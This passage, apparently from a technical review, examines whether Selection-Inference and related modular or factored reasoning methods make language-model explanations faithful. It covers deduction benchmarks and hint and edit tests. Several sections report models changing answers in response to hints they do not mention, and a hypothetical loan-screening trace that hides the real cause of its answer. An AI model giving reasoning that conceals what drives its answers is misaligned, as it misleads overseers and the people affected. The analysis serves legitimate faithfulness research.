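Varied text, however, lets a model rely on other knowledge. When Chung and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to answer without any logical reasoning, its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 59.8% on ReClor and from 51.9% to 53.2% on LogiQA2. A high score on those exams is therefore weak evidence of logical skill. Generated problems at least let researchers isolate deduction and check each step against a known proof.

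The stronger objection is that the DeepMind tests supplied every fact the system needed. Creswell and Shanahan concede that this is unlikely in most real settings. They chose to study reasoning within a given context first and hoped to add fact retrieval later. The assumption matters especially for their design because the selection module, which can't invent facts, has no way to supply a missing one.

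In the published version of *Selection-Inference*, Creswell and her co-authors used science questions from EntailmentBank to argue that SI works beyond generated text, but they gave examples and no accuracy score. One hand-picked example is a question about the energy change in a toaster. Its context has only two statements, and the selection module picks both, so the example doesn't test selection. *Faithful Reasoning* reported scores on such questions, but again supplied the necessary facts.

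Creswell and Shanahan also removed every ProofWriter problem that had no proof. They needed proofs to train the modules and evaluate the traces, and in the open-world version only the unknown statements lack them. This was a good practical reason, but removing those problems meant that "Unknown" was never the right answer in their main test. In their closest test of unanswerable questions, they deleted the facts from ProofWriter problems and left only the rules. Without search, the system returned "Unknown" 69.7% of the time, so it still answered about 30% of the questions without enough information.

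### Deductive tests in 2025 and 2026

ProofWriter and PrOntoQA stop at five steps, which recent models can manage without modules. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tests eight models on 2,400 problems of up to 22 steps, written in Prolog, a programming language for logic. The models must decide whether a set of rules and facts proves a statement, which it does in half of the problems. All eight were nearly perfect on shallow problems. Four open-weight models averaged 97.8% at depth 4 and 89.5% at depth 6. Beyond depth 10, most of the eight fell towards the 50% that guessing would give. GPT-5.5 did best, with 67% at depth 20. Prolog avoids ambiguous wording, so these scores do not show how well the models would handle the same logic in English.

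As problems got deeper, several models increasingly answered that the statement was unprovable, much as SI had tended to answer "Unknown" when run on PaLM. Correct answers often had poor support. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 statements, but its reasoning summaries identified the missing fact for only 34 of them. A limit on output length may also have lowered some scores.

Results on other tests vary widely with the model and the task. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on one proof task, with almost no decline on longer proofs. GPT-5 scored 79% and Claude Sonnet 4 29%. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), all six general models got worse as deductions got deeper, but reinforcement learning on the same kind of problem enabled a 4-billion-parameter model to score 40% at depth 28.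 Only one of the six, with 397 billion parameters, matched that score. A model trained on deduction can thus do some of the reasoning that SI assigned to modules, at least on problems like those in its training set.

Irrelevant text still makes reasoning harder, which was the original motive for SI. In a second experiment, Al-Negheimish and colleagues kept the programs at about 2,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) and varied only the depth of the question. When a question needed no inference, the four open-weight models averaged 85.5%, compared with 99.1% when the program was short. Accuracy fell to 68.3% at depth 10, so length and depth both lowered it. The researchers did not test a modular system, so it is unclear whether a separate selection step would help. A simpler option for problems already written in Prolog is an ordinary Prolog interpreter, which solves even the largest in half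 a second.

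## Does a modular design guarantee faithful reasoning?

*Selection-Inference* calls its traces "causal" and argues that the model "cannot ignore reasoning when producing the final answer", because the model takes its facts only from the context and its inference module never sees the question. The answer therefore has to come from the trace, but the trace may still be illogical or fail to show why the system reached that answer.

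### What the structure leaves open

Creswell and Shanahan guarantee valid traces only if every inference is correct, which they admit they can't ensure. A separate problem is that only one of the four modules in Faithful Reasoning, the inference module, works without the question. On multiple-choice questions, the selection module receives the answer choices as well as the question. If the model is biased towards an answer from the start, it can select facts that support that answer.

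Suppose a bank asks such a system, "Dana lives in Northfield. Will she repay her loan?" and supplies four statements:

- Dana has had the same job for ten years.
- People with steady jobs usually repay their loans.
- Dana missed three payments last year.
- People who miss payments often default.

Suppose also that the model has learned to associate Northfield with unpaid debts. The selection module picks the last two statements, the inference module concludes that Dana may well default, and the halter answers "no". If the question had named a richer district, the selection module might have picked the first two, and the answer would have been "yes". In both cases, the trace is connected and the inference is reasonable. But the district determines the answer through the selection step, even though the inference module never receives it and neither trace mentions it.

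The example is hypothetical, and Creswell and Shanahan did not test for this fault. The example also depends on evidence that points both ways. In a deductive problem with consistent facts, no valid proof leads to a wrong answer, so a biased selection module could miss the proof but could not prove the opposite. ProofWriter problems are of this kind, so they are poorly suited to detecting the fault.

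The trace also doesn't show what happens inside each module. Given that metals conduct electricity and that a spoon is metal, the inference module might combine the two statements or simply repeat a memorized fact that spoons conduct, and the trace would look the same either way.

Whether Dana's trace counts as faithful depends on the definition. *CASE* (2026), which proposes a way to make chains of thought more faithful, calls reasoning faithful if the instruction influences the answer only through the written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses a similar standard and treats any direct route from prompt to answer as a shortcut. Ordinary chains of thought have trouble meeting this standard because the model forms its internal states for the reasoning text while it can see the question, and it can draw on those states when it answers. SI blocks this route between selection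 and inference by passing plain text to a fresh model call. Dana's trace does well by this standard because the district affects the answer only through the choice of facts.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard with four criteria: each step must make a difference to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the reasoning must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. SI's structure mainly ensures that the answer depends on the reasoning. Dana's trace omits a critical cause, the ProofWriter trace that derived the same fact three times has steps that make no difference to the answer, and the trace in which the Sun orbits the Earth is unsound.

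### Tests of context and invented facts

If a system reasons from its context, it should fail when the context is wrong. Creswell and Shanahan gave models science questions with the context from a different problem, and ProofWriter questions with the rules but none of the facts. They compared SI without search to two models that write a proof and then an answer. One is EntailmentWriter, which Dalvi and colleagues built for EntailmentBank, extended to answer questions.

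| System | EntailmentBankQA Task 1, correct context | Random context | ProofWriter, full context | Rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI | 72.4% | 9.4% | 78.3% | 29.5% |
| Proof-then-answer model | 64.6% | 30.0% | 65.4% | 61.2% |
| EntailmentWriter with answer | 50.0% | 23.0% | 53.5% | 53.4% |

SI lost most of its accuracy in both tests, as a system that relies on its context should. But the comparison favors SI because it is the only one of the three models that can return "Unknown". The science questions that Creswell and Shanahan print have four choices, so guessing would score about 25%, close to what the other two models scored with a random context. A system that guessed on about 38% of the questions and returned "Unknown" on the rest would match SI's 9.4%.

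The ProofWriter result is more troubling. Without the facts, SI answered only 30.3% of the problems, but it got 29.5% of all the problems right. If both figures cover the same problems, about 97% of its answers were right, even though no valid proof was possible and guessing would have been right only half the time.

This probably happened because the rules revealed the answers. Creswell and Shanahan kept only the rules needed for each proof, so a rule ending in "the lion is nice" is a strong hint that the lion is nice. They suggest that the proof-then-answer model used this shortcut. SI seems to have used it too, perhaps because its inference module asserted a rule's conclusion even when it wasn't given the facts that satisfy the rule. In those cases the answer still passed through the trace, as the design requires, but the trace did not justify it.

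On EntailmentBankQA Task 2, SI with search invented facts in 0% of problems, compared with 40% for the one-pass proof model with search. This difference comes from SI's use of labels to refer to statements rather than its split into modules, since EntailmentWriter also uses labels and scored 0% while writing its whole proof at once. Adding search raised the one-pass model's rate from 23% to 40%. This may be because the value function's incorrect examples contained only real statements from the context, so it never learned to penalise invented ones.

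Hiding the question from SI's inference module prevents it from tailoring its conclusion to the question. On ProofWriter, by contrast, EntailmentWriter often ended with an inference that suited the question but did not follow from the statements it had selected.

That still leaves ordinary mistakes, which were rare on ProofWriter but not on the science questions, where only 64% of the inference module's conclusions passed the automatic comparison. If each step independently had a 64% chance of being right, a three-step trace would be entirely right only 26% of the time. The true rate could be higher or lower, because the comparison used BLEURT, a learned measure of how closely two sentences match in meaning. A sound conclusion in different words can fail, and an invalid one that resembles the annotators' sentence can pass because BLEURT doesn't check logic.

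### Factored decomposition

The most direct evidence on whether separate model calls improve explanatory faithfulness comes from a different method. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested factored decomposition at Anthropic, an AI company. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the question and breaks it into subquestions.
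2. It answers each subquestion in a separate context, without the original question.
3. It inserts those answers into any subquestions that depend on them, and continues until it has enough information.
4. It reads the original question again, along with the subquestions and their answers, and gives a final answer.

For example, to determine whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model generates questions about when each band formed, gets 1996 and 2004, and answers yes. Unlike in SI, the facts come from the model's memory, and the call that produces the final answer includes the original question. Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite SI among several methods that limit the information available to each step, but they did not run it, so their results apply to SI only by analogy.

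They tested a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets. They also tried an intermediate method, in which the model writes the same kind of subquestions and their answers in one pass.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one pass | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by corrupted reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
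| Accuracy lost to a suggested wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

They adapted the corruption test from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Kaplan and colleagues, 2023), which found that models' reliance on their written reasoning varied widely between tasks. In this test, a model inserts a mistake into one step and writes the remaining steps from there. The original model then answers from the altered reasoning. If its answer stays the same, it may not have been relying on the reasoning. In the other test, the user says that a particular wrong answer is probably correct. The reasoning never mentioned this suggestion, so a drop in accuracy indicates an unstated influence.

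The intermediate method, which writes subquestions in one pass, already tripled the share of answers that changed with corrupted reasoning, so most of that gain came from the subquestion format. But this method did worse than chain of thought at resisting the suggested answer, so that resistance came from the separate contexts. This supports the choice in SI to hide the question from the inference module.

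Factored decomposition doesn't remove the problem in Dana's example. It still lost 9.2 points when given the suggestion, which both the first and last stages can see. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the last stage can ignore subanswers that don't fit its bias. The first stage could also choose slanted subquestions, much as a selection module could choose slanted facts. In a second bias test, where the correct answer to every worked example was "A", the three methods showed no clear difference. All these results come from a single model, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues had no independent record of its reasoning to compare with what it wrote.

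They remark that the SI paper seeks explanations that are faithful by construction but does not explicitly measure faithfulness. This is a fair description of the SI paper, since its human raters judged whether steps were valid. Faithful Reasoning comes closer to measuring faithfulness, because its context tests measure whether answers depend on the information supplied, but these tests don't show why the system chose the facts it did. The corruption test would add little, since on multiple-choice questions the halter matches the choices to the last inference, and changing that inference would usually change the answer. A more useful test would add a suggested answer to the question and check whether the selection module picks different facts.

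### Replacing the inference module with a solver

Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, get a firmer guarantee by replacing the language model in the last stage. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), a language model translates the question into symbolic steps, and a deterministic solver, such as a Python interpreter, computes the answer. For the cafeteria problem in Wei's paper, the model might write 23 − 20 + 6, and Python would return 9. The answer is certain to follow from the program, whereas SI's inference module can still make mistakes.

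But if the model writes 23 + 20 + 6, Python returns 49 just as reliably, because it cannot check the program against the question. The program also doesn't show how the model came to write it. The model could have guessed 9 first and then written a sum that produces it. *Logic-LM* (2023), which translates logic problems for a symbolic solver, says the reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful as long as the formulation is correct.

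Small translation errors can also severely affect results, and a problem can become unsolvable if the translation loses information, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes. One system, LINC, produces several translations and takes a majority vote. This can filter out occasional errors but doesn't explain why the model produced a particular translation. Like SI's selection module, the translator reads the whole question, and every later step depends on its output.

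### Does written reasoning drive the answer?

Recent studies mostly test ordinary chains of thought. A common method is to add a hint to the prompt, such as "the answer is C", and check whether a model that switches to C mentions the hint. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez's group concludes that a chain of thought is not a sufficient explanation without further checks, but accepts that it helps with monitoring and that models may depend on it more for difficult problems.

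Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can be incomplete without being unfaithful. In their own hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the hint. When they replaced the reasoning in those cases with "...", more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, so the reasoning had influenced answers even though it left out the hint.

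They also sampled many chains of thought for each question. If n of them switch to the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k draws mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over questions, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this reached nearly 90% for one model at k = 16, though the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata or marked with black squares, extra samples barely helped.

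Their distinction is sound, and Dana's trace illustrates it because it contains nothing false. But a loan officer who reads that trace still doesn't learn about the district, even if one of 15 other traces would have mentioned it. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount is still dangerous.

Other researchers alter the reasoning itself. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. On grade-school mathematics, this changed the answer 92.5% of the time for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and 87.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini, but only 8.8% for GPT-5.4 and 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. On a test of judging whether reviews were positive, telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary only increased how often removing a sentence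 changed the answer from 14.1% to 15.4%. Instructions alone may therefore do less to make reasoning faithful than restricting the information available to each step.

Their most puzzling result is that Kimi-K2.5 got 2% of the mathematics problems right without written reasoning and 96% with it, yet changed its answer only 1.4% of the time when a step was removed. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the individual steps are arbitrary. A simpler possibility is that the remaining steps often contain enough to recover the answer. In the cafeteria problem, removing "23 − 20 = 3" still leaves "3 + 6 = 9", although the model may well have needed the first step to write the second. Barez and colleagues point out the opposite risk, that edited reasoning may be so unlike what the model normally writes that its answer changes for that reason alone.

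The choice of problems affects the scores too. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, examine studies that score only the problems a model answered correctly. Let C be 1 if the original answer is right and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if the model changes its answer appropriately after an edit to the reasoning. Scoring only correct answers changes measured faithfulness by

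Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

This quantity is positive when a model tends to follow edits on the problems it gets right. On 1,000 arithmetic problems, it raised GLM-5.3's measured faithfulness by 7.4 percentage points. Pan and Pan also cite a 2026 study in which two ways of classifying the same reasoning gave overall scores of 74.4% and 69.7% and ranked the models differently.

Creswell and Shanahan's measurements of trace accuracy have a similar weakness, because they include only problems that a system answered. SI could return "Unknown" on hard problems, while the proof-then-answer models had to answer everything, so SI's traces may look better partly because they come from easier problems.
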